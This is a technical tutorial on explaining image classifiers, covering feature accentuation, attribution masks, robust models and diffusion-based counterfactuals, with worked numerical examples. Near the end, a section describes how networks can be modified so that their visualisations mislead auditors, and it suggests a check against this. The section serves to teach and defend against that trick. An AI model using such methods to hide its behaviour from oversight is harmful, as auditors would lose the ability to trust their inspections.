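This example uses the network's class score as the target and measures distance in the activations of its two units, u₁ and u₂, without any transformations. The score is 3u₁ − 2u₂, and the photograph (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2) has activations of 0.5 and 0.3. The score rises fastest when the activations move in the direction (3, −2), by √13, or about 3.6, per unit of distance. With λ = 4, the penalty per unit of distance is larger than any possible gain in score, so the best image is the photograph itself. With λ = 2, the gain in that direction exceeds the penalty, so the activations move as far as the pixel range allows, to 1 and 0, which gives a score of 3.

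Doubling each unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves every image's score unchanged, but doubles the activations and the distances between them. The score now rises by at most 1.8 per unit of distance, so λ = 2 prevents any change. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore need different values of λ, and one value is even less likely to suit networks with different architectures.

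In a large network, the gain per unit of distance usually varies as the image changes, which leaves a range of λ with intermediate results. *Feature Accentuation* describes a way to find this range from the distance alone:

1. Accentuate a photograph with an extremely small λ, such as 10⁻⁶, and record the final distance from the seed in the penalty's layer. Call this D_max.
2. Repeat with an extremely large λ, such as 10⁶. Call this distance D_min.
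3. Try values in between, spaced by factors of ten, and compute (D − D_min)/(D_max − D_min) for each.
4. Search more finely where this fraction is clearly between 0 and 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that D_max is 42 and D_min is 2, and that λ values of 0.01, 1 and 100 give distances of 40, 22 and 3. The fractions are 0.95, 0.50 and 0.03, so the useful range of λ lies between 0.01 and 100, and λ = 1 is a sensible first choice.

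The researchers did this for 50 photographs on InceptionV1 and VGG11, using the second-highest class score as the target. The useful range of λ varied much more between the two networks than between photographs. One can therefore choose λ once for a given network and penalty layer and reuse it.

The distance does not determine which value in the range is best. When comparing layers and image representations, the researchers generated images with λ from 0.05 to 10 and kept the most natural-looking one. This is reasonable for demonstrating the method but risky for diagnosing a fault, because somebody could choose the λ that best fits their theory. It is safer to choose λ using other photographs and to show a weaker and a stronger version beside the main result.

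A fixed λ can also make a randomisation test hard to interpret. The researchers kept λ at 0.1 while they accentuated a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards four bird classes and randomised more and more of InceptionV1's layers. At first the changes seemed random, and eventually the photograph stopped changing. The altered images clearly depend on the network's weights, but the photograph may have stopped changing only because 0.1 was too large for a network with random weights. Finding the useful range of λ again would test this.

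### When the target was never in the photograph

Gradient ascent can add a feature as well as exaggerate one. *Feature Accentuation* accentuated the class scores that a photograph of an iguana lowered most, including "school bus". Accentuating that score changed the image substantially, although the network had not associated anything in the photograph with a school bus. Someone who saw only the result could easily conclude that the network had detected part of a bus on the iguana.

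How much accentuation changes an image is a poor guide to whether the feature was present, because an image that already shows the feature strongly can change less than one that shows it weakly. In the four-pixel network, the image (1, 1, 0.2, 0.4) already has the highest possible score, 3, so accentuation doesn't change it. The image (0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4) scores only 0.3, and accentuation can change its first two pixels considerably.

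The paper's remedy is to combine the altered image with an attribution map of the original photograph. Any attribution method, such as Grad-CAM for a class score, can produce the map. The map becomes a mask that shows the altered image only in regions where the original photograph supported the target.

Normalising each map separately would hide how weak the iguana's support for "school bus" is, so the mask uses a scale taken from many photographs:

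- m(u) = 0 if u ≤ L
- m(u) = (u − L)/(H − L) if L < u < H
- m(u) = 1 if u ≥ H

u is the attribution at one position. L and H are a lower and an upper percentile of the attribution values pooled from every position in a collection of photographs. The mask completely hides the altered image where u is below L and shows it fully where u is H or higher.

For example, suppose that L is 0.2 and H is 0.6. The table shows three positions in each of two imagined photographs.

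| Photograph and target | Attributions | Normalised within the photograph | Normalised across photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iguana, "school bus" | 0.00, 0.02, 0.05 | 0, 0.4, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Heap of bananas, "banana" | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.875, 1 |

If each photograph's mask is normalised separately, a photograph with no trace of the target gets a mask similar to that of a photograph full of it. On a shared scale, the masks hide the whole school bus and show almost all of the bananas.

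When the collection represents all 1,000 ImageNet classes equally, each class makes up about 0.1% of it. If the target is strong only in photographs of one class, even the 99th percentile of the pool comes from photographs of other classes, and weak, accidental responses will pass the upper limit. Adding more photographs of that class or using higher percentiles avoids this. The program should also pool the maps at their original scale, without first dividing each one by its maximum.

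MACO also produces another kind of map, without computing any extra gradients, by averaging the pixel gradients from all the steps of the search. Fel and colleagues use it to hide unimportant areas of generic visualisations. It would be unsuitable here because most of those gradients come from altered images, so the map could highlight the place where the search had drawn a bus.

A mask cannot be more reliable than the attribution map it is made from. If the map highlights the wrong region, the mask will show an irrelevant change and hide the relevant one, so the map should pass the randomisation and removal tests before the mask is used.

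### Two misclassified photographs

In one of the paper's examples, the network classified a photograph of a barber shop as a truck. To investigate such an error, one sets the target to the wrong class's score. The researchers made the masks for their misclassification examples with Grad-CAM.

In the altered image, the shop's wrinkled curtain resembles the side of a truck, which suggests that the network mistook the folds for the ridges or panels of a vehicle. A map that highlighted the curtain would not show whether its colour, outline or folds mattered.

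One can then test this hypothesis by smoothing out the folds in the original photograph while keeping the curtain's colour and outline. If the hypothesis is right, this should reduce the difference between the "truck" and "barbershop" scores more than a similar edit to another part of the shop does. If the difference hardly changes, feature accentuation has exaggerated something that played little part in the error.

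Another photograph showed archery equipment, which the network classified as a chainsaw. After accentuation, the orange tips of the arrows resembled the saw's handle and the grey shafts its blade. Recolouring the tips and removing the shafts in separate edits would test each part of this explanation. Making both edits together would show whether the network depends on the combination, since an orange object next to a grey strip may look more like a chainsaw than either does alone.

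The target could instead be the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, which leaves out anything that supports both equally. The search may then raise the target by erasing evidence for the barber shop as well as strengthening evidence for the truck. Comparing the two altered images would help separate these effects.

### Fixing common problems

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
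|---|---|---|
| The photograph hardly changes | λ is too large, the noise is too strong, or the target is already near its maximum | Lower λ or the noise; compare the target's value with its values for other photographs |
| The target rises greatly but the change looks like speckle | The search adjusts pixels directly | Use Fourier coefficients |
| Faint patterns cover the background | The penalty measures pixel distance | Measure distance in an early hidden layer |
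| Large hallucinations cover the image | λ is too small | Raise λ |
| Parts of the object move or become distorted | The penalty's layer is too late | Use an earlier layer |
| Tiny objects appear everywhere | All the crops are small | Include crops of nearly the whole image |
| Details look vague | All the crops are large | Include smaller crops |
| The photograph is unrecognisable after a few steps | The learning rate is too high | Lower it and start again |
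| The result has little contrast | MACO keeps the seed's magnitudes | Use Fourier coefficients if the network allows it |
| An object appears that has nothing to do with the photograph | The target had little support in the original | Apply a mask normalised across many photographs |

The useful range of λ depends on the layer and the image representation, so it is best to find that range again after changing either one. This dependence also makes it more important than usual to change only one setting at a time.

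### Transformers and sparse-autoencoder features

The original accentuation tests used only convolutional networks. In vision transformers, high-frequency patterns are harder to suppress, and activations are a less reliable guide to location.

MACO was meant to solve the problem of high frequencies, with mixed success. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared class visualisations for ResNet50 and several larger or newer networks, including vision transformers, and found that both Fourier coefficients and MACO often produced highly repetitive patterns. VITAL's own method searches for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs. For each channel, it sorts the activations of the image and of the photographs, then penalises the differences. This discourages repetition, because an image covered in copies of an eye has too many strong activations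 in the channels that respond to eyes.

VITAL matches how often each activation value occurs, regardless of position. If a channel has activations of (3, 0, 1, 0) in a real photograph and (0, 3, 0, 1) in the generated image, the sorted values are identical, whereas the penalty in feature accentuation would be √20, or about 4.5. VITAL is therefore better suited to portraying a class than to explaining one photograph, though its penalty might help accentuation where repeated patterns are a problem. VITAL takes about 40 seconds per class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

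For a convolutional channel, the accentuation paper used as its mask the channel's own activations, which are already arranged in a grid. In a transformer, attention can make a feature active at one patch because of something in another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found that the patches where a sparse-autoencoder feature was active often differed from the patches that caused the activation. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth, but it also required eyes and a nose. Inserting the patches chosen by the paper's attribution method restored the feature's activation more effectively than inserting the patches where it was most active. For a transformer, the mask should therefore come from attributing the feature's activation to the input patches.

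A sparse-autoencoder feature can be the target, like any other quantity with a gradient. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one set of features on three vision transformers together and used MACO to maximise the same feature in each. Comparing the resulting images shows how different networks represent a shared concept, but the images are generic and do not explain a photograph. Flovik used gradient maps to link a vision transformer's features to photographs, and the maps highlighted a church and an English springer spaniel for the corresponding features.

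Starting from a photograph would require one adjustment to the autoencoder that Thasarathan and colleagues used. It keeps the K largest feature values and sets the rest to zero, so a feature outside the top K has a gradient of zero and gradient ascent cannot begin. One can use the feature's value before this cut-off instead. However, a zero means that the autoencoder did not detect the feature in the photograph, so accentuating it would add new content to the image rather than exaggerate what is already there.

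Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid gradient ascent on the image altogether. They change the network's internal representation of a photograph and use a separately trained decoder to turn the result into a picture. For a patch with representation h, in which feature k has activation z_k, the change is

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k

Here w_k is the feature's direction in the autoencoder, and γ multiplies the feature's activation z_k. If z_k is 2, setting γ to 1.5 adds w_k to the representation, setting it to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 subtracts 2w_k. The change is applied only to the patches that account for at least 80% of the feature's total activation. Because the change is proportional to z_k, it cannot add a feature that is absent from the photograph.

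To test these pictures as explanations, Gu and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. They tested 1,000 features for each combination of network and dataset, with five pairs of photographs per feature. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3, a vision transformer, on photographs of North American birds (NABirds) and on ImageNet.

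| Evidence given to the language model | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with high activations | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| The same, with edited pictures | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Photographs with high and low activations | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| The same, with edited pictures | 74.8 | 76.2 |

The edited pictures helped with birds but made the answers worse on ImageNet. Across two networks and four datasets, adding them to photographs with high and low activations improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven cases and reduced it by 0.7 in the eighth. Adding photographs with low activations helped much more and needs no decoder. The simplest first step in understanding a puzzling feature is therefore to look at similar photographs that do not activate it.

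## Keeping altered images natural with robust models and image generators

Feature accentuation keeps an altered image natural by restricting the search. Researchers have also produced natural-looking changes by training a network to resist adversarial perturbations, which makes its gradients easier to interpret, and by using an image generator to make the changes. Both can give more convincing pictures, but part of what the viewer sees may then come from a network other than the one under study.

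### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises a network's average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises its average loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

minimise over θ:  average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here θ stands for the weights, y is the correct label of image x, and L is the loss. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum trains the network to withstand it. Each training step works as follows:

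1. Add a small random change δ to each image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and move every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any value that has gone beyond ε back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often dozens of times.
5. Change the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting images.

A weighted sum of pixels shows what this does to the input gradient. Suppose a pixel is brighter than mid-grey by u in one class and darker by u in the other. A weight of w on that pixel adds wu to the evidence for the correct class, but an attacker can subtract wε, which leaves w(u − ε). With ε = 0.05, a pixel with u = 0.25 contributes 0.20w, while a pixel with u = 0.01 contributes −0.04w. Adversarial training therefore removes the weight on the fainter pixel, which ordinary training would keep because a thousand such pixels together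 provide a lot of evidence.

The input gradient of a weighted sum is equal to its weights, so when robust training removes many small weights, the gradient loses those faint entries and keeps a few strong ones. Removing these weights also discards useful evidence, which is one reason robust models tend to be less accurate.

### Why robust models have readable gradients

Tsipras and colleagues first observed that the input gradients of robust models agree better with human perception, according to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023). Santurkar and colleagues then used a robust classifier to generate rudimentary images by repeatedly following the gradient of a class. Shah and colleagues found that on BlockMNIST, the gradients of robust models highlighted the informative block, while those of ordinary networks also highlighted the uninformative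 one.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that class scores also act as a rough model of what images look like. Another explanation is that a gradient looks meaningful if it points along the manifold, the thin surface that realistic images occupy in the space of all possible images. Moving along this surface turns one realistic image into another, while moving off it adds something like noise.

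Srinivas and colleagues connect the direction of the gradient to robustness. Split the input gradient g into a part along the surface, g_on, and a part at right angles to it, g_off. Small random noise with standard deviation σ changes the output by about g · u, where u is the noise, and the average square of this change is σ²‖g‖². If the noise only moves the image off the surface, the average is σ²‖g_off‖². The share of the network's sensitivity that lies off the surface is therefore

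ρ = ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖²

This is also the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its component off the surface. For small noise, a network is insensitive to unrealistic changes exactly when its gradient points along realistic changes.

In the four-pixel network, suppose that in every realistic image the third pixel is 0.3 brighter than the fourth. The gradient (3, 3, −2, 2) splits into (3, 3, 0, 0) along the surface and (0, 0, −2, 2) off it, so ρ is 8/26, or about 0.31. The second unit has the same activation on every realistic image, so it provides no information about the class. Robust training could remove that unit without reducing accuracy, leaving the gradient (3, 3, 0, 0).

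This suggests why robust training would reduce off-surface sensitivity first. Unlike lowering sensitivity to realistic changes, lowering sensitivity to unrealistic ones doesn't make classification harder. Experiments with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 support this idea. As Srinivas and colleagues strengthened the robust training, off-surface sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most natural at an intermediate strength, so a more robust model does not always have more readable gradients.

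Srinivas and colleagues measured how natural a gradient looked by comparing it with the direction that makes an image more probable according to a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The hypothesis of an implicit image model also predicts gradients that resemble a generator's, so the experiments do not rule it out. The researchers acknowledge that they have not proved that robust training produces the off-surface robustness they observed.

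They also argue that the relevant surface includes only the parts of an image that carry information about its class, such as a bird but not the background behind it. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier lie on this smaller surface. But a watermark or background that helps predict the class in the training data also carries information, so even the ideal classifier's gradient may highlight it. A readable gradient therefore doesn't guarantee that a network relies on the object.

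### Sharper maps and their cost

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured how adversarial training changes gradient maps. They also tried adding a block that blurs an early layer's activations A:

output = A + C(blur(A))

C is a learned convolution that mixes the channels at each position. The blur removes rapid fluctuations that would otherwise reach the gradient, and the unblurred A preserves detail.

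They compared three versions of a network on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). The table shows their results for plain gradient maps. The Gini index is near 0 if all pixels have equal attributions and near 1 if a few pixels have almost all of it. Relative output stability (ROS) is high if the map changes a lot while the class scores change little, so lower is better. Higher is better for the removal test.

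| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Gini | ROS | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial with blur | 80.3 | 66.8 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5 | 54.3 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
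| | Adversarial with blur | 80.8 | 53.9 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial with blur | 66.6 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable when noise was added to the image, but it worsened ROS on all three datasets. Adding a Gaussian blur recovered much of this loss on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none on CIFAR-10, and ROS remained worse than with ordinary training on all three. With plain gradients, using a median filter instead gave better ROS than ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette. But with integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the median filter gave worse ROS than adversarial training alone.

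The ImageNette networks were hardly robust, with at most 13.5% accuracy under attack, so they are a weak test of what robustness does at this image size. The map measures also cover only images that all three networks classified correctly, which excludes photographs that were misclassified because of adversarial training.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust in the classification rose from 2.02 with ordinary training to 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. Yet the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many errors on these datasets. The maps may have looked more trustworthy because they were tidier.

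### A robust model does not explain the standard one

A gradient map or altered image from a robust model explains that model, not the standard model it replaces, even if both have the same architecture and training photographs. On ImageNette, the standard model classified 96.3% of test images correctly and the adversarially trained one 70.8%, so they must have given different answers on at least 25.5% of the images.

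Robust and standard networks can also rely on different features when they agree on an image's class. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) used an image generator to search for pictures that a robust vision transformer assigned to a class and a standard one did not. The objects kept their shapes but acquired smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The standard network's confidence in the class fell to zero, while the robust network's rose. An explanation based on the robust network would not show how much the standard one depended on texture.

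The same thing happens in the four-pixel example if a robust model has lost the second unit. Its score for the photograph is 1.5, and explaining that score cannot show that the original network subtracts 0.6 because the third pixel is brighter than the fourth.

A robust model can still suggest hypotheses about a standard one. If gradient ascent on the robust model makes an animal's stripes bolder, one can check whether the altered photograph also raises the standard model's score. A rise would show that the standard model responds to bolder stripes, though the stripes in the original photograph might have contributed little to its original score.

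### Visual counterfactuals

A visual counterfactual is an image that is close to a given photograph but that the classifier assigns to another class. For a correctly classified photograph of a cheetah, it might be the same scene with the animal's coat changed so that the classifier labels it "leopard". Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, require a counterfactual to be valid (the classifier assigns it to the target class with high confidence), realistic and close to the original.

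Adversarial perturbations change the network's prediction to the target class and stay close to the original image, but they do not show meaningful features of that class. According to *Latent Diffusion* (2023), earlier methods avoided them by using robust models, allowing only certain edits, using image generators, or combining these approaches.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, add that a counterfactual should show the target class, since otherwise it has only fooled the classifier. This requirement makes sense as a way to exclude invisible noise, but a strict version would also discard some of the most useful results. For example, if a classifier recognises horses by a watermark, its "horse" counterfactual should contain a watermark and no horse, and that image would accurately explain the classifier's fault.

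### Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise, it can generate a new image by removing a little at a time. The method in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, called DVCE, starts from a noisy copy of the photograph instead and uses the classifier to steer the removal:

1. Add noise to the photograph until it reaches step 100 of a 200-step scale, where step 200 is almost pure noise.
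2. Use the diffusion model to predict the noise in the current image x_t, and subtract it to get an estimate x̂₀ of the clean image.
3. Give x̂₀ to the classifier and backpropagate the log-probability of the target class through both the classifier and the diffusion model. Call the gradient with respect to x_t g_c.
4. Compute g_d, the gradient of the distance between x̂₀ and the original photograph.
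5. Shift the average of the next denoising step towards the target class and towards the photograph.
6. Draw a slightly less noisy image around this shifted average, and repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

Step 2 is necessary because most classifiers have never seen noisy images and respond to them unpredictably. If ε_θ is the predicted noise, the estimate is

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a) ε_θ)/√a

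where a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. Suppose that a is 0.64, a pixel's original value is 0.5, and the noise added to it is 1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the diffusion model predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate is (1.0 − 0.54)/0.8, or about 0.58. Väth and colleagues found that giving ConvNeXt, an ImageNet classifier, the noisy image instead of this estimate reduced the proportion of valid counterfactuals from 95% to 37%.

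The shift in step 5 is

μ = μ_θ + Σ_θ ‖μ_θ‖ (0.1 g_c/‖g_c‖ − 0.15 g_d/‖g_d‖)

μ_θ is the average that the diffusion model would use by itself, and Σ_θ is the variance of the step. The classifier's gradient affects the image only through the term 0.1 g_c/‖g_c‖.

Two parts of the procedure keep the result close to the seed. Starting at step 100 preserves the photograph's rough layout, since the noise mainly destroys fine detail. The distance term pulls each estimate back towards the photograph. It adds up the absolute differences between pixel values, which favours a few large changes more than squared differences would. Changing one pixel by 1 or a hundred pixels by 0.01 gives the same sum of absolute differences, but the sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

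Dividing each gradient by its length makes the classifier's influence on the image equally strong even when the classifier responds weakly, so the size of a visible change is a poor measure of how much that change affects the classifier's output.

### The cone projection

With an ordinary classifier, this procedure changed photographs so little that the results resembled adversarial examples. DVCE therefore brings in a separate robust model and computes its gradient r for the same target class. If the angle between r and g_c is at most 30°, DVCE uses r in place of g_c. Otherwise, it uses the direction

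cos 30° × g_c/‖g_c‖ + sin 30° × r⊥/‖r⊥‖

where r⊥ is the part of r at right angles to g_c. All directions within 30° of g_c form a cone, and this direction lies on the edge of the cone nearest to r. A small step along it still raises the classifier's log-probability at 87% of the maximum rate, because cos 30° is 0.87.

Two unrelated gradients are almost at right angles in a space with so many dimensions, so the direction is about 0.87 of a unit along the classifier's gradient and 0.5 of a unit along the robust model's. The classifier's part barely changes the picture by itself, so most of the visible change may come from the robust model.

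Väth and colleagues tested this by including a classifier with random weights among those to be explained. They generated counterfactuals from 300 ImageNet photographs towards similar classes, with and without the cone projection. They checked how often other trained networks assigned the counterfactuals to the target class. The ranges in the table cover the results from these networks.

| Classifier explained | Target class according to that classifier | Target class according to other networks | The same, without the cone projection |
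|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 1–20% |
| Swin transformer | 90% | 30–64% | 1–28% |
| AlexNet with random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% |

The random network has learned nothing about any class, yet other networks recognised the target class in roughly a fifth of its counterfactuals. Without the cone projection, they recognised it in almost none, so the robust model must have supplied the recognisable features. The results were similar for ConvNeXt and Swin, which suggests that most of the features visible in their counterfactuals also depended on the robust model.

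Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any image that the explained classifier does not assign to the target class. This would remove all of the random network's images but keep 95% of ConvNeXt's, including those whose visible features came from the robust model.

The original evaluation of DVCE did not address this problem, because its main comparison with other methods used a robust classifier and no cone projection. In a study, 20 participants judged 62.0% of DVCE images to have meaningful changes, compared with 48.4% for a method that optimises pixels directly, but they considered only 34.7% of the DVCE images realistic.

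### Generators that need no robust model

DiG-IN removes the robust model and uses Stable Diffusion, a generator that accepts text prompts. It runs the generator without random draws after the start, so the final picture depends only on the starting noise and the numerical codes for the text. The classifier's gradient can then pass back through the entire generation process to these inputs. To make a counterfactual, the program:

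1. captions the photograph, for example "an image of a dog at the beach";
2. finds starting noise and codes that reproduce the photograph;
3. replaces the class name in the caption with the target, giving "an image of a cat at the beach";
4. adjusts the noise and codes to raise the target's log-probability, with a penalty for changing the background.

A segmentation model separates the object from the background, so the object can change freely. A large object then doesn't have to stay as close to its original pixels as a small one does. But this method also discourages changes to the background, so the result may not show that the classifier relies on the background.

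In a user study, participants preferred DiG-IN's counterfactual in 59.5% of cases and DVCE's in 18.1%, and rated them equal in the rest. They found 76.0% of DiG-IN's images realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's. These figures measure appearance, and a convincing cat is mainly evidence of what Stable Diffusion has learned about cats, because step 3 puts the cat into the picture before the classifier has any influence.

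DiG-IN can also target a hidden unit, protecting the object while letting the background change. Raising the activation of a unit linked to the class "fiddler crab" added sand, and lowering it removed sand. The crab changed very little, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed a lot. This is better evidence about the classifier than a realistic cat is, because the prompt did not specify a different amount of sand and the class score responded to the change.

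Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, also avoid using a robust model. They compute an adversarial attack through a diffusion model, which filters out high-frequency noise. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, built a classifier into the diffusion model. The classifier works through a layer of concepts that people can name, and changes to these concepts guide the counterfactual. This removes the need for a separate classifier that can cope with noisy images. However, the resulting pictures explain the built-in classifier, so they don't directly help explain one already in use.

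### Separating the generator from the classifier

A generator can add realistic details that don't affect the classifier. When turning a dog into a cat, it may change the ears, eyes, fur and tail together because they occur together in its training images, even if the classifier responds only to the ears. It can also remove details that do affect the classifier. For example, if faint noise raises the "cat" score, a generator trained on clean photographs will tend to remove that noise. For hidden units, an earlier method that optimised pixels reached higher activations than DiG-IN's pictures did, but mostly with artificial patterns.

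Several checks help to separate the two contributions.

Details that appear both with and without the classifier's gradient do not need the classifier. One way to find them is to keep the same random noise and either set the weight on g_c to zero in DVCE or stop DiG-IN after replacing the class name. Augustin and colleagues found that the prompt change alone often gave images with low confidence in the target class and made more changes than necessary, so the part to examine is the difference between that image and the final one. Repeating the comparison with different noise helps identify accidental differences, because a small push early in the process can have large effects later.

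Running the procedure with random weights in place of the classifier's trained ones, as Väth and colleagues did, tests whether the counterfactual's features come from the classifier. If the counterfactual still shows the target class, something else is supplying them. If the method uses a robust model, the procedure can also be run without that model.

To test the edits individually, you can divide the changes into regions, such as the ears and the tail, then restore the original pixels in one region at a time and record the score. You can then apply each edit by itself to the original photograph. A visible seam could also affect the score, so it helps to blend the borders and include an unimportant region as a control.

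Doing this in both directions is worthwhile. Suppose a generator changes the four-pixel photograph from (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2) to (1.0, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6), raising the score from 0.9 to 2.7.

| Edit | Score with only this edit | Score with every edit except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten x₁ and x₂ | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Darken x₃ | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Brighten x₄ | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The edit to x₃ or the edit to x₄ is enough by itself to switch off the second unit and raise the original score by 0.6. Undoing only one of them therefore has no effect, which makes both look irrelevant. Undoing both lowers the final score to 2.1.

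**Real photographs can confirm errors found with generated images.** Using DiG-IN, Augustin and colleagues generated images suggesting that CLIP, a model that compares images with text, confused waffles with waffle irons. They then confirmed the error by finding real photographs of waffles that CLIP misclassified in the same way.

Using other classifiers to check whether a counterfactual shows the target class is less informative, because networks trained on the same photographs may share the same shortcut. For example, graffiti is common on ImageNet's freight cars, so several networks might classify a graffiti-covered wall as a freight car.

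### Choosing an approach

| | Regularisation alone | Robust model | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network explained | The one in use | The robust model | The one in use, limited to images the generator can make |
| What it requires | Suitable crops, penalty layer and λ | Adversarial training, usually with lower accuracy | A generator suited to the photographs, and sometimes a robust model |
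| Main risk | Speckle or hallucinations | Features that the standard model does not use | Realistic details that the classifier ignores |
| First check | Mask regions that gave the target little support | Score the altered image with the standard model | Repeat without the classifier's gradient |

Regularisation alone is the best place to start when explaining why a network responded to a particular photograph, because no second network adds features to the image. The changes may look less polished than a generator's, but they are easier to attribute to the network being explained.

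A robust model is a good choice if it is already in use, or if the owner is willing to replace the standard model with it and accept lower accuracy. Training one only to get clearer pictures of a standard model is hard to justify.

A generator is most useful when the answer may involve a change of shape, such as a saloon car becoming a convertible, which gradient ascent from a photograph is unlikely to produce. It also takes fairly little computation. Väth and colleagues generated 92,400 images in about two days on four A100 graphics processors, or about 7.5 processor-seconds per image. Generators are unsuitable for studying cues that realistic photographs rarely contain, such as compression artefacts or sensor noise, because the generator may remove the cue that the classifier uses.

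## Testing whether an altered image explains the response

An altered image can look natural and still misrepresent the network, as the iguana accentuated towards "school bus" did. The table lists the requirements an altered image should meet before anyone treats it as an explanation, and describes a convincing image that would fail each one.

| Requirement | A convincing image that fails |
|---|---|
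| It raises the target through units that already supported it in the photograph | An animal that looks right but raises the score through units that were inactive before |
| It depends on what the network has learned | A sharpened copy of the photograph, which would be the same for any weights |
| It helps people predict the network's response to other images | A vivid texture that leads people to the wrong prediction |
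| It exaggerates something that influenced the original response | A new object in the background |

*Feature Accentuation* reports experiments on internal processing, dependence on the weights and people's predictions. It doesn't test whether the exaggerated features influenced the original response. That test would require editing those features in the original photograph.

### Networks built to mislead

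Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, modified InceptionV1 so that generic visualisations of its units had nothing to do with what the units respond to in photographs. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. The researchers trained a classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualisation at any stage of the search. They then replaced F with a unit A, which works as follows:

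B = relu(D − kE)

C = relu(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a constant larger than any activation. Suppose D is 2, F is 5 and k is 100. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 5, and A has the same activation as the feather unit. For a visualisation, E is 0, so B is 2, C is 0, and A has the same activation as the donut unit. Activation maximisation applied to A therefore produces a donut, although in photographs A responds only to feathers.

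Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to give every unit in the last layer the visualisation of a different unit. A variant produced pictures of the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E occasionally gave the wrong output.

Their other method, which needs no classifier, adds a silent unit to the output of an existing unit. The silent unit's bias is so negative that no training image activates it. Visualisations usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, so the search activates the silent unit, which then determines the picture. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to give all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

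Both methods require control over the network, which a company trying to hide something from an auditor might have. Geirhos and colleagues present them mainly as proof that visualisations can be unrelated to how a network behaves on photographs.

Feature accentuation starts from a photograph, so E would begin at 1 and the gradient would come from the feather unit. This circuit would not misdirect the optimisation at first, but someone could train E to recognise accentuated images as well. A silent unit could misdirect the optimisation as soon as the target rose above its natural range. An easy precaution is to record the target's highest value over a large set of photographs and check that its value on the altered image stays below that.

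### Comparing internal routes

Visualisations can take an unusual route through a network even if nobody has tampered with it. To check for this, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations in each layer of an unmodified InceptionV1. They computed the average rank correlation between photographs of the same class (s_same), between photographs of different classes (s_diff), and between visualisations and photographs of the same class (s_vis). They then rescaled the result for the visualisations:

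path similarity = (s_vis − s_diff)/(s_same − s_diff)

A path similarity of 1 means that a visualisation of a cat activates the layer as a photograph of another cat would, and 0 means that its activations resemble a cat's no more than those of a pizza photograph do. For example, if s_same is 0.6, s_diff is 0.2 and s_vis is 0.25, the path similarity is 0.05/0.4, or about 0.13.

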